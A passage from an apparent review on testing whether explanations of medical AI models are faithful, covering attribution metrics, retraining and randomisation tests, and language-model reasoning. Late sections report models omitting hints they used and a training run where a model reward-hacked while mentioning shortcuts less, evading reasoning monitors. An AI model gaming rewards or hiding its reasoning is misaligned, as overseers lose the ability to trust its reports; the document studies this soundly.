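Deletion and insertion use only the order of the attributions and ignore their sizes. Infidelity checks the sizes too, by treating an attribution as a prediction of how the score will respond to changes in the input:

infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here I is a change the tester subtracts from the input, φ·I is the drop in the score that the attributions predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower values are better.

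Which explanation scores better can depend on which changes the tester chooses to try. In the previous section, the Shapley values against a patient with no findings were 0.2 for L, 0.3 for B and 0.3 for W, while LIME in a very small neighbourhood gave 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. If the tester removes one finding at a time, the LIME coefficients predict every drop exactly, so their infidelity is 0, while that of the Shapley values is 0.06. If the tester removes two at a time, the Shapley values still have an infidelity of 0.06, but that of the LIME coefficients rises to 0.12, because they predict a drop of 1.2 when B and W are removed together and the actual drop is only 0.6.

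A related metric, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of features with baseline values and correlates the resulting drops in the model's output with the sum of each group's attributions. An explanation can score well if its attributions have the right relative sizes, even if they are all too large or too small.

Another metric is completeness, or whether the attributions add up to the score difference they are meant to explain. As Sarpong and Commey note, methods that have this property by design pass automatically. Even the Shapley explanation that assigns zero to the culture order passes. A vendor who reports this result has confirmed that the software's arithmetic is correct, which is worth knowing but is little evidence of whether the explanation would reveal a shortcut.

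### Inputs unlike any in the training data

Setting a finding to 0 in the sepsis formula describes a patient who could exist, but removing a feature from a real model's input often creates an unrealistic case, such as a living patient with a blood pressure of 0 or an X-ray with a black square over the lungs. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its score may fall because the altered input is unusual, even if the removed feature did not matter.

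Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A standard network classified 76.7% of a large set of photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, so the first network's accuracy fell mostly because the altered images were unfamiliar to it.

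The choice of replacement for a removed patch also affects medical benchmarks. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared explanation methods on a model that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The model is a transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to combine information from them. The researchers removed patches by painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, or masking their attention. Attention masking blocks a patch inside the network, so it needs no replacement.

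With black patches, a random ranking had an area under the deletion curve of 0.355, and the methods that explain a specific class ranged from 0.346 to 0.358, so the test could hardly distinguish any of them from chance. With attention masking, the random ranking had an area of 0.512, while Grad-CAM and a transformer method called gradient attention rollout both had 0.336. HiResCAM, which corrects Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients, did worse than Grad-CAM, with 0.417. The proof in HiResCAM's favour covers only certain convolutional networks, so this result does not contradict it.

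Poolpol and colleagues regard attention masking as the most principled of the four options, and a test that separates explanations from random rankings is more informative than one that does not. Attention masking may still favour some methods for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. It also requires a transformer and access to its internals, which a hospital that buys a finished product may not have.

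### Retraining without the named features

Hooker and colleagues' own solution was a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30% or more with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images so that it can adapt to the changes. The more accuracy falls, the better the method was at finding informative pixels.

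An initial test of retraining the model after removing features used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. It deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as useless features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all the useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

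On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking. Only methods that combined many noisy estimates by squaring them or taking their variance did clearly better. The study required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each, so few hospitals or regulators could repeat it for a product under review.

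ROAR also tests a different network from the one users will see. Suppose a sepsis model relies on the culture order, and the records also contain an antibiotic order that nearly always accompanies it. After the tester erases the culture order, the retrained model can use the antibiotic order instead and remain just as accurate. An explanation that correctly named the culture order would then get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone, so they recommend testing at several levels of removal.

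Another problem is that the score partly depends on the shape of the highlighted area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half the pixels in photographs of birds without using any explanation to choose them. The retrained network classified 71% of the test images correctly when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so scattered gaps lose little information, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

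This gives methods with smooth heatmaps an advantage. Song and colleagues blurred the heatmaps of several methods and baselines on three datasets and ran ROAR again. The blurred versions scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the side effects of removal. Blurring uses neither the model nor the data, so it cannot add information about the model and may destroy some. A better ROAR score therefore does not show that a heatmap is more faithful, unless the heatmaps being compared have patches of similar size.

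### Randomising the model

A researcher can also test an explanation by altering the model rather than the input and checking whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned. They compared the heatmaps for the same image before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorise them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a heatmap of a CT scan stays the same when the model has learned random diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how the model relates scans to diagnoses.

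Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps barely changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its attributions lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. But when they displayed only the sizes of the attributions, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, so a viewer could easily mistake an untrained network for a trained one.

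Failing this test is strong evidence against using a method to examine a model, but passing it shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. Grad-CAM passed, but it also highlighted the part of an image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had disconnected from the output, as described in the previous section.

The result can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained model but not for a random one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. One likely reason is that a photograph of a single bird has only one object to outline, so even a method that responds to the weights may produce similar heatmaps for both models. A clinical version of the test would need images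 with several structures that a model could plausibly use.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can check explanations against a known answer by training a model to rely on something they have added to the data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with a model that estimates bone age from hand X-rays. They pasted a hospital tag onto every X-ray in the youngest age group, so that the model could recognise the group by the tag. In other versions, they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead.

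They then checked whether the model had learned the shortcut by adding the tag to X-rays that it had placed in other age groups. They counted the model as relying on the tag if this moved more than 85% of those X-rays to the youngest group. They also trained normal models, for which adding any of the shortcuts moved fewer than 10%.

The ideal heatmap for a model that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored 0.65 to 0.67 for similarity to this ideal, and guided backpropagation scored 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. But all four methods still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal when the normal model, which did not rely on the tag, was shown tagged X-rays. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot tell whether the model uses it. All the methods had trouble with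 the blurred background.

The task is even harder if the auditor does not know what to look for and has only X-rays without tags. For three of the four methods, the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar on such images, so the shortcut left some trace. But an auditor normally has no clean copy of the model for comparison.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned that shortcuts were possible. The median fell to 2 only when participants had been warned and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS):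 Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022) is a reply that proposes a measure for comparing how well all types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts. Even if some methods do detect them, users would still need to know which methods those are.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) examined why heatmaps highlight shortcuts that a model has not learned. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. The first version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the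 watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups of networks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the heatmaps gave that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the class during training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps also resembled the output of an edge detector. Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous features of the test image affect the attributions far more than what the network has learned.

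Some of these highlights may nevertheless be faithful. The networks that had never seen a watermark became slightly less accurate when half the images had one, with AUROC falling from 0.90 to 0.87. The watermark must have affected some of their outputs, so a heatmap that highlighted it was not simply wrong. The experiment is stronger evidence against inferring that a model has learned a shortcut because a heatmap highlights it. Anyone who already suspects a shortcut can test for it directly by adding the watermark or hospital tag to some images, removing it from others and seeing whether the predictions change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this to establish which of their models relied on the tag.

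### Agreement with a radiologist's outline

Many medical studies test heatmaps by comparing the highlighted area with a radiologist's outline of the disease, without altering the input or the model. In an influential early example, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew their own so that the researchers could see how well people agree. One measure was the overlap, which is the area in both the heatmap and the outline divided by the area in either. The other was the hit rate, the share of images in which the most strongly highlighted pixel fell inside the outline.

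Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods overall, but its overlap was on average 27% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% worse. It did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model's AUROC was 0.97 but the hit rate was only 36%.

A result like this could mean that the model found the device but the heatmap pointed elsewhere, or that the model relied on something else in the image and the heatmap showed this correctly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which happened. More outlining would not help, because the measures assess plausibility by comparing a heatmap with a radiologist's judgement, and the model is not part of that calculation.

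Training a model to produce better-looking heatmaps shows the difference in practice. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to identify three types of brain tumour on MRI scans from 233 patients. One version had an extra training objective, which rewarded the network when the Grad-CAM heatmap of a cropped or flipped scan matched the heatmap of the original. The tumour outlines played no part in training. The results, averaged over five ways of dividing the patients into training and test groups, were:

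| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Most highlighted pixel inside the tumour | 27% | 36% |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11% | 18% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Agreement with the outlines improved, but the faithfulness metrics moved in different directions. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the variation between the five divisions, and the researchers used a single random seed, so the study does not establish that faithfulness got worse. However, it shows that a developer could report a clear improvement in overlap without consistent evidence that faithfulness improved.

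Other researchers had found that information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain a scan shows, can reveal the type of tumour in this dataset. A heatmap concentrated on the tumour could therefore fail to show what a model uses. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, although the most highlighted pixel lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. Akter and colleagues do not claim that the networks used information outside the tumour, since poor heatmaps could produce the same figures.

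Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran both kinds of test on vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. They covered each of the 256 squares of a chest X-ray with grey in turn and recorded how far the model's margin in favour of its answer fell. They then compared the resulting map of the squares that affect the answer with heatmaps of the model's attention weights. For MedGemma, a medical model, the rank correlation was −0.10 on one dataset and +0.06 on another. Both are close to zero, so the heatmap gave almost no indication of which squares mattered. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the X-ray in 99.1% of cases. Any heatmap of the X-ray would suggest that the model had relied on the image, even though the image hardly affected the answer.

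Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers to show that their tests can identify a good heatmap. These controls are less convincing than the rest of the study. One classifier placed 21% of its heatmap inside the radiologist's outline, about the same as the best result for the vision-language models. In the insertion test, its heatmap beat a random ranking by only 0.024, and the differences for the vision-language models were as large, in one direction or the other. The experiment with grey squares is better evidence, and the researchers report that no other filling produced a positive correlation on the first dataset.

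They also covered the area a radiologist had marked and compared the effect with that of covering a random area of the same size. For CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, covering the marked area had a much larger effect on one dataset but not reliably on another. A model can evidently use the expected part of the image at one hospital but not at another, so a hospital would have to repeat the test on its own images.

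### Choosing between metrics that disagree

Shanklin and colleagues offer an account of why faithfulness metrics disagree and of how to choose one. They propose a general formula for metrics that keep the model fixed and vary the input. Every such metric involves three choices:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester runs through the model.
- The assessment is the rule for what response counts in the explanation's favour.
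- The aggregation is the way of combining the results into one number.

They rewrote eight existing metrics in this form and proved that each rewritten version ranks explanations in the same order as the original. All except faithfulness correlation end by taking an average.

| Metric | Comparison | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Apply a chosen set of changes | The attributions predict each change in the score |
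| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random groups of features | Larger attributions go with larger drops |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | The score drops |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Replace top-ranked regions step by step | The score drops early |
| Prediction gap on important features | Add noise to the top-ranked features | The score changes in either direction |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the named features | The score stays high |
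| Insertion area | Restore top-ranked features step by step | The score recovers early |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Add noise to all the other features | The score stays the same |

Shanklin and colleagues proved that such metrics can conflict by constructing a four-input model and three explanations of one of its outputs. The first explanation scores best on infidelity, the second on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the metrics can conflict even when a model does not behave erratically.

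Researchers might disagree in this way because they mean different things by faithfulness, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement has another cause. Everyone agrees that an explanation must be accurate about the model, but an explanation such as "low blood pressure" is ambiguous. It could mean that the score depends on low blood pressure or that low blood pressure is enough to produce the score. Its accuracy cannot be judged until someone settles which claim is meant, and that depends on the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and its purpose. The metric should then be chosen to test that claim.

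The sepsis alert supports their argument. A nurse who suspects that a badly fitted cuff gave a false blood pressure reading wants to know whether the high score depends on that reading. Comprehensiveness measures this, and the score does depend on it, since removing B lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3. A reviewer might worry that the model gives a high score to everyone with a culture order. The reviewer can check this with sufficiency, which shows that the model does not, because keeping only W gives a score of 0.1. An average of the two metrics would not answer either person's question.

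Others draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 comparison of fidelity metrics by Miquel Miró-Nicolau, Antoni Jaume-i-Capó and Gabriel Moyà-Alcover, who judged some of the metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues also cite Steve Azzolin and colleagues, who questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for networks that process graphs.

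Disagreement alone does not justify this pessimism. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both be calculated exactly and still disagree about the sepsis score, just as ranking two patients by height can give a different order from ranking them by weight. But some disagreements are measurement errors of the kind the sceptics have in mind, and the purpose of an explanation cannot account for them. In Poolpol and colleagues' study, painting patches of a breast scan black made the explanation methods nearly indistinguishable from chance, though no clinical purpose calls for doing this. Nor does any purpose explain why a blurred heatmap should count as more faithful.

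Shanklin and colleagues leave room for such errors by accepting that choosing what replaces a removed feature may sometimes be a matter of measurement and sometimes part of the claim. Even in their own case study, on the reasons lenders give for refusing credit, the purpose was a reason to prefer one kind of baseline but did not determine how to divide an effect that two features produce together. Their formula also leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, and would need extending to cover the randomisation test, which also changes the model.

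Their argument therefore helps a tester decide what to measure, but the tester must still show that the measurement works. At a minimum, the metric should distinguish the explanation from a random one of similar shape, and the result should hold when the tester removes features in a different way. Showing this is much easier for a risk score with a dozen inputs than for an image. A tester can replace one patient's blood pressure with values from similar patients and keep the record realistic. For the three-input sepsis score, the tester can list all eight outputs and check any claim directly. Almost every way of removing a region from an image creates a picture that no scanner would produce, so the sceptics' case is stronger for images.

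## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a prediction in sentences, which are easier to read than a list of attributions but harder to test, because they contain no scores to compare with the model's behaviour. When a clinician reads that "the low blood pressure and raised lactate suggest sepsis", the model may have written this while working towards its answer, or afterwards when someone asked for its reasons, or a second language model may have written it about the first model's prediction. Each kind of text has a different connection to the computation behind the prediction, but the reader often cannot tell which kind they are reading.

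### What could make the text faithful

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each depends on everything that came before. Reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, comes before the answer, so it is part of what the model uses to compute the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* writes this in two steps:

r ~ p(r | x), then ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x, r)

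Here x is the question, r is the reasoning and ŷ is the answer. The sign ~ means the model draws the text on the left from the probabilities on the right. Both x and r appear in the second step, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but the model can also answer directly from the question and write reasoning that has no effect on the answer.

When a language model explains its answer afterwards, it samples the explanation z from p(z | x, ŷ), where x is the question and ŷ is the answer. The explanation cannot have influenced the answer, but it can still be faithful if the model draws on the internal calculations that produced the answer or on reasoning text it wrote earlier. Researchers call this privileged access, because an outsider who sees only the question and the answer does not have it. But the model can instead give reasons that usually go with such an answer, as a well-read outsider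 could.

A language model that explains another model's prediction has no access to that model's calculations. Its explanation can reflect them only through the information someone gives it, such as a table of Shapley values, and any error in the table will carry over into the explanation.

### Deleting a cited finding

A tester who can run the model can check what any of these texts cites, without looking inside the network:

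1. Give the model a case and record its answer and the findings it cites.
2. Delete one cited finding, or change it to a normal value, and leave the rest of the case alone.
3. Run the model again and see whether the answer changes.
4. Restore the finding and repeat the test with the next one.
5. As controls, rerun the unaltered case several times and delete findings that the model did not cite.

This is the comprehensiveness test from the previous section, applied to prose. The controls matter because language models often give different answers to the same question.

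Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran the first four steps on six models and 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models included GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM. Each model reasoned step by step, cited five key clinical concepts and chose one of five answers. The researchers then removed the explicit mention of one concept from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed.

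Only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal by this standard. The share was lowest for symptoms (19.2%) and highest for anatomical terms (31.8%), with pathology at 21.2%, diagnostic findings at 26.1% and treatments at 31.1%. Bolla and colleagues advise clinicians to be especially careful with explanations that rely on symptoms. That advice is based on 156 symptoms and 170 anatomical terms, which were sorted by an automatic rule. The boundary between the two categories is not obvious. In the paper's worked example, a newborn's cleft palate and small jaw count as a symptom, while a malformed vessel at the heart counts as anatomy.

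The same example shows why the controls matter. GPT-4o-mini answered that the newborn would have low levels of parathyroid hormone. Removing the jaw and palate findings from the case did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did. "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", which the model also cited, counted as causal too. Neither is a finding in the case as printed, since the first is the model's own diagnosis and the second restates its answer. Unless the researchers deleted the answer option itself, something other than the removal of these two concepts probably changed the answer.

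The deletion test had no control for such changes, but another experiment in the study suggests how common they are. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question while keeping every clinical detail. Averaged over the six models, rewording changed the answer more than a fifth of the time, about as often as deleting a cited concept did. But the models differed greatly. For MedGemma, deletions changed the answer in 23% of cases and rewording in 10%, so many of the deleted concepts probably mattered. For OpenBioLLM, the figures were 28% and 51%, so the deletion test provides little evidence of which concepts the model used.

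The test can also miss concepts that a model uses, because it records only whether the answer changes. High lactate in the sepsis example would count as unused, since removing it lowers the score without stopping the alert. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues and lost context can make their figure too high or too low.

This affects how to interpret their finding that cited concepts were causal less often for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). They suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language. A simpler explanation is that a model often gets a question right because several findings point to the same answer, so deleting any one of them doesn't change the answer. When a model is wrong, it is more likely to have been nearly tied between options, so any alteration can change its answer.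 The study also found fewer causal concepts when a model gave the same answer on every run, which fits both explanations.

### When a second model writes the explanation

Hospitals may prefer to keep a conventional risk model and have a language model turn its attributions into prose. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) tested this arrangement on a network that predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The network uses age, sex, education and cognitive tests, plus four costlier sources: an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid protein, spinal fluid and a genetic test. Many patients lack some of these four, so the software has to fill in the missing data.

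Kamalov took 307 patients with complete records and hid every possible combination of the four costly sources. He could then restore a hidden test and see how the prediction actually changed. Language models received the prediction, the Shapley values and some of the patient's measurements, and wrote 51,200 reports of up to 200 words each for a memory clinic doctor.

The first errors arose before any language model was involved. Between 12% and 23% of the total attribution went to tests the patient had never had, depending on how the software filled in the missing values. When it used average values, the result also depended on the baseline. The missing tests got 18% of the attribution when the baseline was drawn from a sample of real patients, but exactly zero when it was the average patient, because the filled-in values then matched the baseline. The choice of baseline also explains the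 zero for the culture order in the sepsis example.

The language models then added errors of their own. Kamalov compared three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, under four sets of instructions. With the fourth set, software checked the claims in each report against the attributions and the prognostic network, and sent any that failed back for revision up to three times.

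| Instructions | Missing tests acknowledged, open-weight models | Correct claims about the value of a missing test, open-weight models | The same, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report | 47.9% | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| Write a report and say which tests are missing | 88.1% | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Fill in a fixed template | 84.8% | 40.5% | 81.5% |
| Fill in the template, then correct failed claims | 83.6% | 69.4% | 99.9% |

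A claim about the value of a missing test is a prediction of whether its result would change the assessment. Kamalov counted a shift of at least ten percentage points in the predicted risk as a change. The open-weight models predicted a change in 71% of these claims, but the test changed the assessment in only 26% of cases. A doctor who believed these claims might order a lumbar puncture that would not change the prediction much.

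Checking against the network worked for these claims because the software could extract them and had a measured answer for each. It did not help with claims about whether a finding raised or lowered the risk. In a sample of reports, the software recognised only 120 claims about the direction or ranking of findings, while a language model acting as judge found 8,615 about direction alone. According to the judge, 57% of the reports that open-weight models wrote under the simplest instructions had at least one direction wrong. With the template, 74% of directions were correct for the smallest open-weight model and 92% for the largest.

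Claude Sonnet 5.5 got only two of 4,228 directions wrong, though the judges were also Claude models and had been calibrated only on reports from open-weight models. Even a perfect score would show only that the prose matched the Shapley values. The claims about missing tests are stronger evidence of faithfulness, because Kamalov compared them with what the network did. Some reports confused the two kinds of claim, for example by stating that a PET scan was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, when that contribution came from the value the software had filled in for the missing scan.

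### Predicting a model from what it writes

More favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, which makes their test a form of counterfactual simulation. A model first answers a yes-or-no question about a short profile, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer sees the profile, the answer and a second profile that differs in one or two features, and predicts the model's answer to the second. The observer does this with and without the explanation. The measure is:

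normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 75% of the time without explanations and 83% with them, the gain is 0.08/0.25, or 32%, which means the explanations removed about a third of the errors. A gain of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they misled observers.

The study covered 18 models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and used 7,000 pairs of profiles from seven datasets, three of them medical. The second profile in each pair came from the real data, which avoids the impossible patients that deletion can create. The observers were five language models, some of which were also among the 18. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains from 11% to 37%. The results were similar when observers saw the reasoning text instead of the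 explanation meant for users.

Any sensible text about heart disease might help an observer. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better for all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. This is evidence of privileged access, and it held even for the Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning text to draw on. Still, explanations from a model with no access to the computation being explained produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Perhaps models that give the same answer tend to use similar criteria, so one model's account also fits another. Or perhaps the observers mostly needed a reminder of what usually matters in heart disease.

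Explanations can also mislead. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Both choices spared the women, which a reader could not tell from the stated principle.

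### How far the two results conflict

Bolla and colleagues found that most cited concepts could be deleted without changing the answer, while Mayne and colleagues found that explanations carry useful information about the model. Both findings can hold for the same explanation. For example, a model might flag any patient with at least two of four warning signs, and give that rule as its explanation for flagging a patient who has all four. Deleting any one sign leaves three, so the patient is still flagged and none of the cited signs counts as causal. But someone who reads the explanation can predict the model's answer for every other patient.

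An explanation could also pass the deletion test and fail the prediction test. Suppose it named the one finding that decided the answer but described its effect backwards. Deleting the finding would change the answer, so the finding would count as causal, but an observer who believed the explanation would predict the wrong answers.

The two studies also used different questions and models. Bolla and colleagues used long exam cases with many overlapping clues, and some of their models were small or older. Mayne and colleagues used profiles with a limited number of features and two possible answers. Neither group ran the other's test, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from the measures and how much from the models and questions.

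The 37% gain makes it hard to dismiss these explanations as uninformative, but nearly two-thirds of the observers' errors remain. An average over thousands of cases also does not tell a doctor whether the finding cited for one patient affected the prediction. The deletion test comes closer to answering that question, provided that the tester also reruns the unaltered case. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

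### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, a tester can ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. The tester then takes the cases in which the model switches to that option and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In a clinical setting, the hint could be a referral note that names a suspected diagnosis. If the model adopts that diagnosis but its reasoning discusses only the symptoms, a doctor may mistake the repeated diagnosis for an independent second opinion.

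Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more encouraging comparison from the same period, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. However, that comparison used only hints that invited the model to agree with someone.

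The test has become less informative for newer models because they seldom follow the hints. Mayne and colleagues call this a vanishing signal, since a model that ignores a hint gives the tester nothing to check. They quote Anthropic's documentation for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Ignoring planted hints is good in itself, but it does not show that an influence the model did follow would appear in its reasoning.

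*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. As the researchers sampled the reasoning more times, the chance that at least one version mentioned the hint rose steadily. They also estimated how much of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the reasoning text, and found a significant effect even when the text never mentioned the hint. The reasoning would then be incomplete but still part of how the model reached its answer.

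Only 36% of the mentions reported by the study's automatic judge were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones, so any count of silent cases is uncertain. The objection also matters less to a clinician than to a researcher. A doctor needs to know if the referral note changed the diagnosis, and reasoning that reflects the note's influence without mentioning it doesn't provide that information.

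Other tests alter the reasoning itself. Researchers cut it short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, then check whether the answer changes. If reversing a key step leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably did not depend on that step. But it may instead have corrected the mistake or relied on the relevant fact learned in training. To try to prevent the model from relying on such facts, some researchers make it unlearn the knowledge behind a step and then ask the question again. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the scores substantially, which suggests that the procedure itself disturbs the model.

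That thesis also describes an experiment in which training a model to do better on one test of its reasoning did not reliably improve its results on the others. The tests evidently measure different properties, as the metrics for feature attributions do.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that translates the network's internal state behind each word of the reasoning into readable terms, layer by layer. A classifier then uses the result to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The classifier must be trained on examples already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so it inherits the weaknesses of the test used to label them.

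### Training that changes what a model mentions

Further training can make reasoning text less informative, even if it is informative today. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes engaged in reward hacking, earning a good score without doing the task as intended.

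During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning could have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, which removed the direct pressure on it, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The pressure was therefore the likely cause of the drop in mentions, although the first run was small and not part of any production model.

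The developers of a clinical model could unintentionally create the same pressure. If doctors rate the model's reasoning during training and mark it down for citing anything unmedical, such as a colleague's earlier order for a blood culture, the model can get better ratings by not mentioning the order while still relying on it. Its reasoning would become more plausible but less faithful, and the doctors' ratings would not show the loss of faithfulness.

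## Measuring whether people decide better

An explanation is useful if it improves people's decisions. Experiments that test this are easy to get wrong, because an explanation can make people follow a model more often, feel more confident or take longer to decide without making their decisions any better.

### Four arms and the comparison that counts

A trial of the "top reasons" in the San Diego sepsis alert would need four arms, or groups of randomly assigned nurses who see different information:

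| Arm | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|
| No AI | The patient's chart |
| Prediction alone | The chart and the alert |
| Prediction with explanation | The chart, the alert and the model's top reasons |
| Prediction with placebo explanation | The chart, the alert and a list of reasons with no true information about the model |

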